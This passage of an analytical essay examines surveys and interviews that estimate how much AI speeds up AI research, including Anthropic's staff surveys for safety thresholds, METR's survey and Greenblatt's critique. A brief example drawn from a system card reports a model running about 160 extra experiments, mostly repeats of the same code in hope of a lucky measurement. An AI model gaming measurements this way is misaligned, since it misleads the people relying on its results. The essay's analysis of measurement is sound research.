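The direct answers range from 1.5x to 20x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put their average at about 5x on a logarithmic scale. When they combined each researcher's separate factors, the average came to 14x. They suggested the difference was unsurprising, given how uncertain the subject is and how little time people had spent on it.

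The individual answers don't consistently show the gap between 14x and 5x. Only Researcher 3's factors multiply to a number far higher than the direct answer. Researcher 1's two methods agree fairly well, and Researcher 5's factors come to about 1.5x, half of that person's lowest direct estimate. If Kokotajlo and Lifland took the middle of Researcher 3's range, replacing that product with the same person's direct answer of 20x would lower the average from 14x to about 5x. So the claim that people give higher numbers when they break a problem into parts depends largely on one interview.

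Multiplying the factors somewhat misrepresents the researchers' estimates. Most of the savings applied only to the experimental part of a project, so a 2x saving did not make the whole project twice as fast. The savings also overlap. Several interviewees said that teams already catch most bugs in small trial runs, so eliminating bugs saves little on the large runs that use the most compute. Researcher 2 listed four more technical improvements, including better data curation and better optimizers, at 2x each. These multiply to 16x, but the researcher expected overall progress to be only 3.3 times as fast.

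The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink. Researcher 4 expected it to fall sharply after the first few years' worth of progress, as it would if the best ideas ran out. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to rise. Researcher 5 thought three years' worth of progress would take one year and ten years' worth would take one or two, but these estimates are inconsistent if ten years' worth takes only one year.

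The researchers disagreed partly about how well companies work today. One thought that competent people already design experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another believed that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that an automated company would run more of those. One said that companies already use their chips very efficiently, while another saw big losses from poor communication and from teams doing work of doubtful value. These opinions are about how a company works without AI, which people also have to imagine when they estimate the current multiplier.

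Forethought found the interviewees through professional contacts and thought their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Even so, their typical answer is lower than a common formula would predict. With Greenblatt's constants, the formula gives about a 16x speedup in overall progress from 30 times as many people working 30 times as fast, if each doubling of staff adds 60% to output. Only one of the five interviewees gave a clearly higher estimate.

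### How small surveys get into the forecasts

The main question Kokotajlo and Lifland asked on the AI 2027 form was how much faster research would go if everyone at the respondent's company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. They guessed 4x before seeing the replies. The median of eight answers was 6.25x. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments, the median was 3.25x.

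Estimates of similar quantities vary a lot here too. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post that criticized the scenario's large speedups, one commenter estimated that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best. That is a similar measure to the 3.25x for taste, but about three times as large. The difference grows when forecasters extrapolate. Kokotajlo and Lifland define one of their future systems as exceeding the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best, which means squaring the ratio. This gives about 10x from the 3.25x figure and 100x from the commenter's.

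The forecast also uses the 6.25x in a less visible way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that going from today's mix of staff to all-best staff would capture half of the 6.25x gain on a logarithmic scale, so they used its square root, 2.5x. They then estimated the multiplier from a fully automated and superhuman research staff by two methods, one starting from Forethought's 5x and the other from informal polls about compute. They got 24x and 26x, and called the agreement surprising. Both calculations include the 2.5x from the same eight friends, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters also tried multiplying separate factors and got 417x, which they set aside because it felt too high.

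Six AI safety researchers told Kokotajlo and Lifland that having ten times as much compute would make their research only 1.18 times as fast at the median, and that having a tenth as much would slow it to 0.6 times its current speed. If research speed scaled as a constant power of compute, the first answer would imply an exponent of about 0.07 and the second about 0.22. The difference may be real, since a shortage of chips could easily slow research more than a surplus speeds it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought frontier research needs more compute. The adjusted figure implies an exponent of 0.4, close to Greenblatt's 0.45, but as with the 1.05x, it depends about as much on their adjustment as on the responses.

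### The 2026 interview study

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. The others were mostly academics, with a few from industry and nonprofits.

The interviewers asked how participants expected AI to accelerate research in the coming years, which milestones would show that it was happening, and what governments and companies should do about it. None of the 14 core questions was about how much AI was speeding up research at the time. Earlier work had a similar focus. In 2024, Epoch AI asked eight researchers which tasks AI would automate and when. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) described a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters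 (people with strong forecasting records). One question was how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

A few remarks in the 2025 interviews bear on the current speedup. One frontier company researcher expected a future system like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to add 5x to their coding speed, which suggests that they did not think existing tools had reached 5x. The same researcher pictured working at three to five times the current speed at a later stage, when AI handles parts of a research project by itself. Both figures are for one person's work, not a whole company's.

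Another frontier researcher thought automation was coming gradually and objected to treating it as a sudden event, "as if it's something that's not happening today". A third said that human time "currently is a very key constraint on progress". If so, AI that saves researchers time should noticeably speed up their company. But compute also came up as a possible limit on automation in 11 of the 25 interviews, so it is unclear from the study which constraint was stronger in 2025.

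Interviews by Field and colleagues help explain why the choice of acquaintances matters. Frontier researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Lab staff pointed to their direct experience of how quickly the systems had improved. Others noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the labs, and that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate. This sample wasn't random either. About one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants.

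Participant 25, a researcher at a nonprofit, thought it would be most useful to "directly measure uplift at frontier companies" that were trying to do AI research with AI.

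## Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times about how much more productive its models make them. The average answer was about 1.5x in August 2025 and about 4x in April 2026. Between surveys the company changed who answered, what it asked and which kind of average it published, so some of the rise may not be due to better models.

### The August 2025 survey

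*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the largest survey with published details, which covered 132 engineers and researchers. At the time, the company's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%. About one in seven put their current gain above 100%.

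Anthropic points out that the share of work in which staff used Claude and their average productivity gain both more than doubled in a year, but productivity itself rose by only a quarter, from 1.2 to 1.5 times the level without Claude. If the whole gain came from the work in which people used Claude, a 20% gain from 28% of the work means that Claude made that part about 1.7 times as productive, and a 50% gain from 59% of the work means about 1.85 times. This rough estimate suggests that Claude became only slightly more useful per hour of use, and that staff gained mostly because they used it for twice as much of their work. Staff gave the earlier year's figures from memory, which Anthropic lists as a weakness of the survey.

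About half of the respondents (68) volunteered after seeing the survey in internal Slack channels. Anthropic recruited the rest by messaging 5 to 10 people on each of 20 selected teams, and 64 of the 207 people it messaged replied. The company warns that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The answers were not anonymous, and respondents were rating a product their employer sells.

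Anthropic also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each type of task and how much they produced. For almost every type, respondents reported slightly less time and considerably more output. Some people reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to fix its code or work out what it did, or because they kept going with problems they would once have abandoned. The company couldn't tell what people did with the time they saved.

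Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included dashboards, documentation, small repairs to messy code and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Such extra work inflates estimates of speed more than estimates of value. If respondents counted it in full, but an hour of it was worth only half as much as an hour of their other work with Claude, the 50% gain shrinks to about 35%, or to about 20% if the extra work was worth nothing. Some respondents may have already discounted it, but the published averages don't show how many did.

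Anthropic acknowledged METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. It said those developers had worked on large codebases they knew well, and that its own staff tend not to give Claude such tasks. Knowing when to use Claude could well increase the real gain, but it doesn't make people better at estimating it.

### Two small surveys for safety decisions

Anthropic ran its next two surveys to help decide whether a new model had reached a danger threshold called AI R&D-4. Under its safety policy at the time, a model reached this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety document published with the model in November 2025, Anthropic argued that asking staff might be cheaper and better than building a representative set of research tasks. The existing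 automated tests were also becoming less useful, because new models passed nearly all of them.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research and engineering tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and then estimated their productivity gain. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would count as evidence against the model having reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below 3x.

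The median gain was 100% (2x) and the mean was 220% (3.2x). Two participants called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with substantial caveats, but nobody thought it had crossed the threshold. Using the median instead of the mean may have affected the test, because the mean would have exceeded Anthropic's "3x" limit if that figure meant a multiplier.

The 18 people reported widely different gains, even though they used the same model at the same company and most were among its heaviest users. Nine reported gains of at least 100%, and the other nine reported less. For the overall mean to be 220%, the top nine must have averaged at least 340%, or 4.4x.

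Most participants said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the software around the model, which lets it edit files and run commands, contributed more to the gain than the model did. This makes it hard to tell how much of a reported gain comes from a newly released model. For example, someone who estimates the gain "from Opus 4.5" may be rating a year of improvements to tools.

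In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It explained that heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Anthropic described these as more modest than its earlier results from "superusers". The mean was lower, but the median was the same. Without one answer of 700%, the mean would have been about 115%.

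The main question in that survey was whether better tooling could probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of their own gain from AI. When Anthropic contacted all five, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

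This is a high rate of misunderstanding for a question Anthropic had written carefully, and the company expects such assessments to become much more ambiguous. It did not describe a similar follow-up with the 11 skeptics, some of whom might have changed their answers in the other direction. It also did not report any follow-up on the productivity estimates, which use a vaguer concept than replacing a colleague.

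### Mean, median and geometric mean

Estimates of productivity gains are usually skewed. Few people believe that AI slows them down, so hardly any answers are much below 1x, but there is no upper limit. The choice of average can therefore change the headline figure by a factor of two or more. Suppose seven engineers give these multipliers:

1.2x, 1.5x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 6x, 20x.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the seven answers divided by seven, the median is the middle answer, and the geometric mean is the seventh root of their product. The table shows all three, and how they change if the engineer with the highest answer says 10x instead of 20x.

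| Average | Top answer 20x | Top answer 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.0x | 3.6x |
| Geometric mean | 2.95x | 2.7x |
| Median | 2x | 2x |

Which average is best depends on why the answers differ. If the seven engineers were equally productive before AI and their answers are all correct, they now produce as much as 35 did, and the arithmetic mean of 5x describes the group's combined output. If instead AI helps all seven equally and each is as likely to guess double the true figure as half of it, the geometric mean is the better estimate, because doubling and halving cancel out when multiplied. The arithmetic mean would tend to be too high, since 2 and ½ average 1.25. The median is the safest choice if a few people give wild answers, but it would be 2x even if the three engineers above the middle had each become a hundred times as productive.

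None of these averages gives the speedup of a project in which people must work one after another. If the seven engineers each did an equal stage of one project in sequence, the project would go only about 2.2 times as fast, because the stages that AI sped up least would take most of the time.

Anthropic published means and medians for the Opus surveys but a geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure. The means and medians still set an upper limit on the Opus geometric means.

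| Date | Respondents | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x | below 2x | at most 1.5x |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 3.2x | 2x | at most about 3x |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2.5x | 2x | at most about 2.3x |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | technical staff | unpublished | unpublished | about 4x |

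The geometric mean therefore rose by a factor of at least 1.7 in about two months, between February and April. That increase is too large to come from the choice of average. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, but a different mix of respondents or a different question could also account for some of the difference. The jump between August and November also shows how much recruitment can matter. In August, about 18 people (14% of respondents) reported gains above 100%, and Anthropic called them its internal power users. In November it surveyed 18 people, most of whom it had recruited because they were power users.

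### The 4x estimate for Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card reports that Anthropic asked technical staff about their productivity uplift from the model "relative to zero AI assistance". Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The card does not give the number of respondents, how Anthropic chose them, or the wording of the question. Anthropic did not publish the median, which would also be about 4× if the answers were spread evenly on a ratio scale.

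The baseline is clearer than in the earlier cards, because "zero AI assistance" also excludes the older models staff already used. The 4x therefore measures the combined effect of Mythos Preview and every other AI tool, and much of it would remain if the company withdrew only the new model. The estimate is also based on brief use. Anthropic opened an early version of the model to its staff on February 24 and published the card on April 7, so nobody outside the earliest testers had used it for more than six weeks.

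Anthropic wrote that it took the 4x figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience with the model, but it estimated its overall progress multiplier at below 2x.

Another part of the card gives a reason to doubt what people say about a new model in its first weeks. Staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to tell who deserved the credit.

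This is useful evidence about how enthusiasm fades, but only indirect evidence about the 4x figure. Anthropic was checking claims of dramatic discoveries, and a person can get four times as much done without the AI discovering anything. The company also acknowledged that it checked only positive claims. Claims chosen for being impressive usually look less impressive after a check, and Anthropic didn't look for contributions that people had overlooked.

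The card also includes examples of failures from daily use. One user asked the model for a tutorial on optimizing code for a particular kind of chip. The user caught four factual errors and twice asked the model to check its facts, but still found mistakes afterwards. In another case, after the model finished optimizing some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeating the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement. People who estimate the time saved on tasks like these can easily forget to subtract the time spent on errors, or to ask whether the extra work was useful.

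In a separate survey for the same card, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four more gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on the tools around it. In February, before the follow-up conversations, five of 16 had given similar answers about Opus 4.6. The share was about the same (28% and 31%), while the productivity estimates had gone up by more than two thirds. Answers to the replacement question may depend on weaknesses that had barely improved, such as handling ambiguous week-long projects, rather than on tasks that people can hand over in an afternoon. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall again if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't do so this time.

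### Greenblatt's objections

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt criticizes the 4x figure as very unlikely to be true in its most natural sense. He also thinks Anthropic published too little for anyone to know whether it meant the figure that way.

He thinks the natural reading is a serial labor acceleration of 4x, as if technical staff could do four hours of unaided work in each hour. His own guess is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, although he has little confidence in either. He also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x, but he doesn't say how many he has spoken to.

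The difference would matter a great deal to his forecasts. One central milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. He expected it in about four years, but would expect it in about 1.3 if he came to believe the 4x. His estimate for AI matching humans across AI research would drop from five years to 2.5. Almost all of the change would come from concluding that current models were already much closer to automating research than he had thought, and little from any further speedup from AI.

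The 4x and the 1.55x could both be honest answers to different questions. Suppose an engineer spends a seventh of her 40-hour week supervising AI on coding tasks that it makes 22 times as fast. The same work would take her 160 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report 4x. A rule like the one METR uses to value a mixed week would instead take the geometric mean of the speedups, weighted by the time she spends on each activity. By that rule, her week is worth 22^(1/7), or about 1.55, times what it was without AI.

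However, this example assumes an engineer who uses AI for very little of her week, and Anthropic's staff used Claude in 59% of their work in August 2025. If AI speeds up 59% of the hours and the whole week would take four times as long without it, the same rule gives a value of 2.9x. The ambiguity of the question alone can't easily bring a widely used tool from 4x down to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x. Staff would also have to be doing many tasks of little value, or overestimating how long the work would take by hand, or both. The August survey showed that staff do some tasks of little value, although not on the scale needed here, and it couldn't test whether they overestimate the time.

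Greenblatt's criticism of the publication is harder to answer. Anthropic's claim was consistent with a radical change in AI research, but outsiders could not use the model, and the claim was almost the only direct public evidence of the model's effect on research. The phrase about taking the estimate seriously also left unclear whether 4x was Anthropic's own view or only the average opinion of its staff.

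He asked Anthropic to publish the survey's exact question and how long people spent on it. In his view, if Anthropic had put little effort into the survey or did not think it meant much, it should say so or leave such surveys out of future cards. It should also tell readers if the answers mostly reflected a general feeling about the model that would have been much the same under any definition. He also wanted precise estimates from the company and from named leaders such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, with their reasons, even if Anthropic had to redact some of them.

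His preferred solution was for a third party to survey or interview staff, managers and leaders at all the AI companies in the same way. Failing that, he would rely on well-informed staff with an interest in forecasting AI. Another option is to collect detailed information about people's work and have somebody else estimate the acceleration from it, deducting for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Staff would then describe the work they did last week, which they know best, and wouldn't have to make the difficult comparison with a company that has no AI.

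Greenblatt's proposal does not address a problem with surveying only people who have thought hard about AI forecasting. They are likely to know the published estimates, including his, and may anchor on them. Reporting their answers alongside those of a broader sample would show how much the answers depend on understanding the question, and would take little extra work.

Greenblatt made a smaller objection to Anthropic's argument that AI had not caused the recent jump in its models' capabilities. Anthropic also said that, even if AI had caused the jump, the credit would go to the earlier models that helped build Mythos Preview, not to Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He considers this a minor to moderate problem. Anthropic had other grounds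 for its conclusion, including interviews with the people responsible for the advances.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published afterwards

The next cards for models at or near the frontier gave less detail on the subject. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, which combine direct estimates of productivity with data on usage and output. It said competition made it hard to be fully open about these measures, and its description of them included no new staff survey average. Anthropic said the measures showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment, but one "well short" of a lasting doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

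In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used almost the same summary but called the acceleration "short" of a doubling instead of "well short". Without the numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change was an editorial accident or reflects a new estimate. Anthropic added that the measures showed no jump when staff got Opus 5, and that a much better model would have led to more signs of adoption. Neither card's account of the measures gives the question wording, the sample or the views of named leaders that Greenblatt had asked for.

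The 12x self-rating from autumn 2026 is three times the April figure of 4x, but it comes from staff who used Anthropic's best internal model. Like the heavy users in the Opus 4.5 survey, these people may have work that suits AI unusually well. The two figures therefore don't show how much the typical employee's estimate rose.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, which is the closest available comparison from another company. We can put the answers on the same scale as Anthropic's if we assume, as before, that each doubling of a team adds 60% to its output. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, which implies a serial labor acceleration of about 1.4x. Someone who believed the acceleration was 4x should be willing to give up about 87% of the team, and someone who agreed with Greenblatt's 1.55x, about 48%.

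Part of the gap between the companies' figures arises because OpenAI asked only about coding agents, while Anthropic asked about all AI. This difference would make OpenAI's figure too low as an estimate of the total gain from AI, as would any tendency for researchers to find it harder to imagine losing colleagues than losing software. On the other hand, a team that lost its agents for three months would have to change its habits and change them back, which would make the figure too high. These effects would have to be very large to turn 1.4x into 4x. People who had to weigh AI against their colleagues gave an answer close to Greenblatt's, while Anthropic's staff, who could name any multiple without giving anything up, gave one more than twice as high.

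## METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers several versions of the speedup question, and their median answer ranged from 1.4x to 3x depending on the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI asked different people different questions about different tools, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their results comes from wording.

METR argues for surveys mostly on practical grounds. Surveys are cheap, and AI companies can easily run them on their own staff. Trials are expensive and may become more so, because as AI improves, doing the same task without it takes more extra effort.

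### Who answered

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Most did not work at frontier AI companies. On average they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months, and used coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR found respondents on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), in university and conference directories, on X, and among its own staff and their contacts. This is a convenience sample, meaning people METR could reach rather than a random draw from a defined group. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each.

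If METR had drawn 349 people at random, the sample median would almost certainly have fallen between the 45th and 55th percentile of the wider group's answers. The five answers behind AI 2027 leave a much wider range. But when only one in 50 people answers an email, who replies matters more than chance. METR suspects that people who start and finish such a survey may have thought a lot about the subject or have unusual views on it. Heavy AI users reported larger gains, so if they were also more likely to reply, the medians are too high.

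### Four ways to ask

One of METR's four main questions was about speed, and the other three were about value, which METR defined broadly as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

| Question, paraphrased | Type | Nearest of Greenblatt's quantities |
|---|---|---|
| How long would the tasks you did have taken without AI? | Speed | Current work acceleration |
| How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | Value | Serial labor acceleration |
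| How many copies of you, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would your team need to replace you? | Value | Parallel labor acceleration |
| What fraction of the value of your work would remain without AI? | Value | Serial labor acceleration, after inverting the fraction |

METR used three versions of the value question partly to check them against each other. It had also noticed early on that people disagreed about which version was easiest to think about.

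The months and fraction questions should give nearly the same result. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work without AI should also say that half the work's value would have remained. The copies question should give a higher number. The engineer in the earlier example, whose serial labor acceleration is 2x and parallel labor acceleration is about 2.8x, would answer "two months" and "about 2.8 copies".

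Contrary to both expectations, METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the months and fraction questions, and answers to the copies question were not clearly larger than answers to the months question. METR said the ordering surprised it.

Some of the discrepancy could arise even if respondents answered carefully. People tend to do their most important work first, so someone whom AI makes twice as fast would lose less than half the value of her month's work without it. If value grows with the square root of the work done, she would keep about 71% of the value, which means AI multiplies it by 1.4. But she would need two months without AI to produce the same value, which is a 2x speedup. METR intended the two questions to be equivalent, but they are equivalent only if the last task of the month is worth as much as the first.

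The answers about copies may have a simpler explanation. An engineer with several small, separate projects could hand them to two or three colleagues without much coordination. Respondents may also have just repeated their answer to the question about months.

### The medians

The medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. METR got broadly similar results when it used each person's answer to whichever value question they preferred.

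METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median value multiplier was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents therefore expected its growth to slow, from about 54% in the year to March 2026 to 25% in the year after. They had used coding agents for only seven months on average.

The 1.3x for March 2025 matches what developers believed during METR's trial early that year, when they thought AI had sped them up by about 32%. However, those developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. The agreement therefore shows that people remember their impressions fairly consistently, but those impressions may have been wrong in both cases.

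METR expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers because of Cadillac tasks like the engineer's dashboard, and was surprised that the gap was not wider. It calculated that a person who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 3.9x, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work.

Some gap between speed and value uplift would appear even without such tasks. If AI made coding five times as fast for the engineer in the earlier example, who divides her week evenly between design and coding, her speed uplift would be 3x and her value uplift, by the same square-root rule, about 2.2x. The survey's medians for value uplift are somewhat lower than that, and a modest amount of low-value work would account for the difference.

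People may instead have answered the value questions while still thinking partly about speed, which METR believes is common. If so, the true value uplift is lower than 1.4x to 2x, and the small gap is a sign of the confusion the survey was meant to avoid.

### Why METR's own staff gave the lowest answers

Reported gains in value were larger among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, used Claude Code or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), or worked at startups. Heavier use may cause larger gains, but people who benefit more from AI also have more reason to use it, and enthusiasts may both use it more and rate it higher.

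The answers from startups fit Lifland's prediction that people outside the frontier companies would report larger speedups, but a proper test would require asking people inside a frontier company the same questions.

METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know from METR's earlier research that people overrate AI's effect on their work, and correct for it.
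- They know the same research and correct too much.
- They do a different mix of tasks from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to move toward tasks where AI would help them most.

METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. If it is right, most of the other respondents probably overstated their gains, and the staff's lower answers are closer to the truth. If the staff gave lower answers because of their mix of tasks, those answers are not evidence of how accurate anyone else was.

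METR's staff do save time with AI. In an exploratory analysis of coding agent transcripts, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff did their Claude Code tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast in January 2026 as they would have without AI. The researcher who made the estimate considered it a loose upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower, since people who save 90% of the time on some tasks don't produce ten times as much value. Because METR's staff work on the difference between time saved and value produced, they may simply have answered the survey's value question as METR meant it.

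In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also expected the Anthropic employees who had thought most about the question to give lower estimates. Both groups may have read the same skeptical research, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

### Checks on the answers

METR checked whether each person's answers agreed with one another. The three value measures were moderately correlated, about as expected for measures of slightly different things. Respondents may have noticed that METR was checking for consistency and adjusted their answers to fit. A correlation also can't reveal an error that affects every answer equally, such as overrating AI by half on all three questions.

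METR also gave each response penalty points for oddities and removed the 10 of 359 with more than five points. The most common oddity by far was reporting activities that added up to at least 150% of the working week. The next most common was claiming that AI's value had declined or would decline. Only about a third of respondents had no oddities.

METR set a high threshold for removing responses. Suppose someone said that last month's work would have taken two months without AI, that half its value would remain, and that the team would need 20 copies to replace them. The copies answer is ten times what the other two imply, but METR's rules assign it only four points, so the response stays in. Most of METR's main findings don't depend on the threshold. The median for speed is the most sensitive, because it lies close to a boundary between answers, and the forecast for 2027 rises somewhat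 under very strict rules.

The most informative check was on the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR read their descriptions of their work and, where it could, looked at what they had produced:

| Respondents | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 2 | It could see public output and was confident that they had overstated their gains |
| 2 | Their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do |
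| 1 | Agents really were doing an impressive amount of work, but this was probably a gain in speed or quantity rather than value |
| 2 | It had too little information to judge |

METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. It acknowledges that the exercise was ad hoc and left plenty of room for its own bias, and some of the work may have been valuable in ways that outsiders can't see. METR also checked only the highest claims, which are the most likely to be exaggerated. Seven people out of 349 barely affect a median, so the finding is weak evidence about the typical respondent, but it is a stronger reason to distrust arithmetic means.

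Overall, METR judged that medians this high are plausible as true value multipliers, but that respondents might well have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

### What people would pay to keep AI

The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. If pay tracks the value of work exactly, this matches a 1.4x uplift, since someone with that uplift would lose 29% of the value of their work without AI. Someone with a 2x uplift would lose half. The median sacrifice is therefore consistent with the bottom of the range of the survey's median estimates of value uplift.

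METR considers this weak evidence. It did not ask for salaries, so Claude Opus 4.6 guessed them from each person's employer and location, and METR checked only some of the guesses. The median answer was sensible, but the answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary.

A more basic problem is that employees don't collect most of the value they create. An engineer who produces twice as much for her company usually isn't paid twice as much, so she could lose little from a month without AI. She might still pay to keep it because her work would otherwise be tedious or she would fall behind her colleagues. Each additional dollar of lost income also hurts more than the last, which is another reason that what people would pay differs from what AI is worth.

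METR suggests three ways to improve the question. The first is to take AI away from some respondents for a month, with a known probability, so that careless answers have consequences. The second is to ask what the employer would give up, which avoids the problem of whether the worker or the employer gets the value. OpenAI's later question about giving up compute or headcount is similar, though OpenAI described no plan to take away anyone's agents. The third is to ask about other tools, such as the internet or a calendar system. If people would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar, the answer for AI would mean much less.

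METR found in its trials that it has become difficult to take AI away from participants. In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR let all participants keep AI and randomly assigned each of them one of two models.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

The survey can't be used to estimate a multiplier for Anthropic or OpenAI. Its respondents mostly used public tools, while Anthropic's staff had early access to Mythos Preview from late February. Lab engineers also have agents set up to work with their own code. Both differences would make AI more useful inside the companies than outside, but waiting for compute has the opposite effect.

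The survey is more useful for showing how much the wording can matter. Suppose the staff of a frontier company gave the same median answers, and a forecaster treated each one as a serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt's formula would then give:

| Median answer | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (lowest of the value questions) | 1.20x | 1.14x |
| 2x (highest of the value questions) | 1.46x | 1.31x |
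| 3x (the speed question) | 1.83x | 1.55x |

The same people, working with the same tools, would appear to speed up overall progress by 14% or by 55%.

METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys might have reported speed on the tasks they do now, which would make their estimates too high. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that speed and value are related at Anthropic as they were in METR's survey. If the logarithm of value uplift is a fixed fraction of the logarithm of speed uplift, a 4x speed uplift corresponds to a value uplift of between 1.5x and 2.4x. The low end is close to Greenblatt's 1.55x.

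But the February survey of 16 Anthropic staff doesn't fit this explanation well. Their median gain from Opus 4.6 was 2x, which is the top of METR's value range and well below its speed median. Either lab staff were not reporting speed in February, or they were and had gained less speed than outsiders, which would be odd. This makes the April figure of 4x look more unusual. According to METR, that figure came from a poll of 130 people on Slack, a detail missing from Anthropic's account in the card.

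### METR's recommendations

METR mainly advises AI companies to define the quantity they are measuring carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends a large enough sample and a shorter questionnaire than its own, since many participants complained of fatigue. It would ask managers or researchers who study productivity, rather than individual contributors, how much more value the company's employees create with AI.

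Managers see what a team delivers, and METR thinks people closer to decisions about spending on AI tools may give more grounded and less biased answers. Its survey included founders and managers, but the main questions asked respondents about their own work. The idea that managers give better estimates is plausible but untested. Managers at a company that sells AI also have an incentive to report favorable results. Asking managers and staff separately about the same team would show whether their answers differ.

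METR had already criticized the way Anthropic surveys its staff in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the survey of 16 people about Opus 4.6. One question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, although the difference is crucial for a safety decision.

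In the survey's opening line, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to help rule a higher safety level in or out. In another heading, it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought that following up with only the five less skeptical respondents could also have biased the result, though it saw no sign in the summaries it received that Anthropic had pressed them hard. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so Anthropic was wrong to report that no participant thought the model had met it. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

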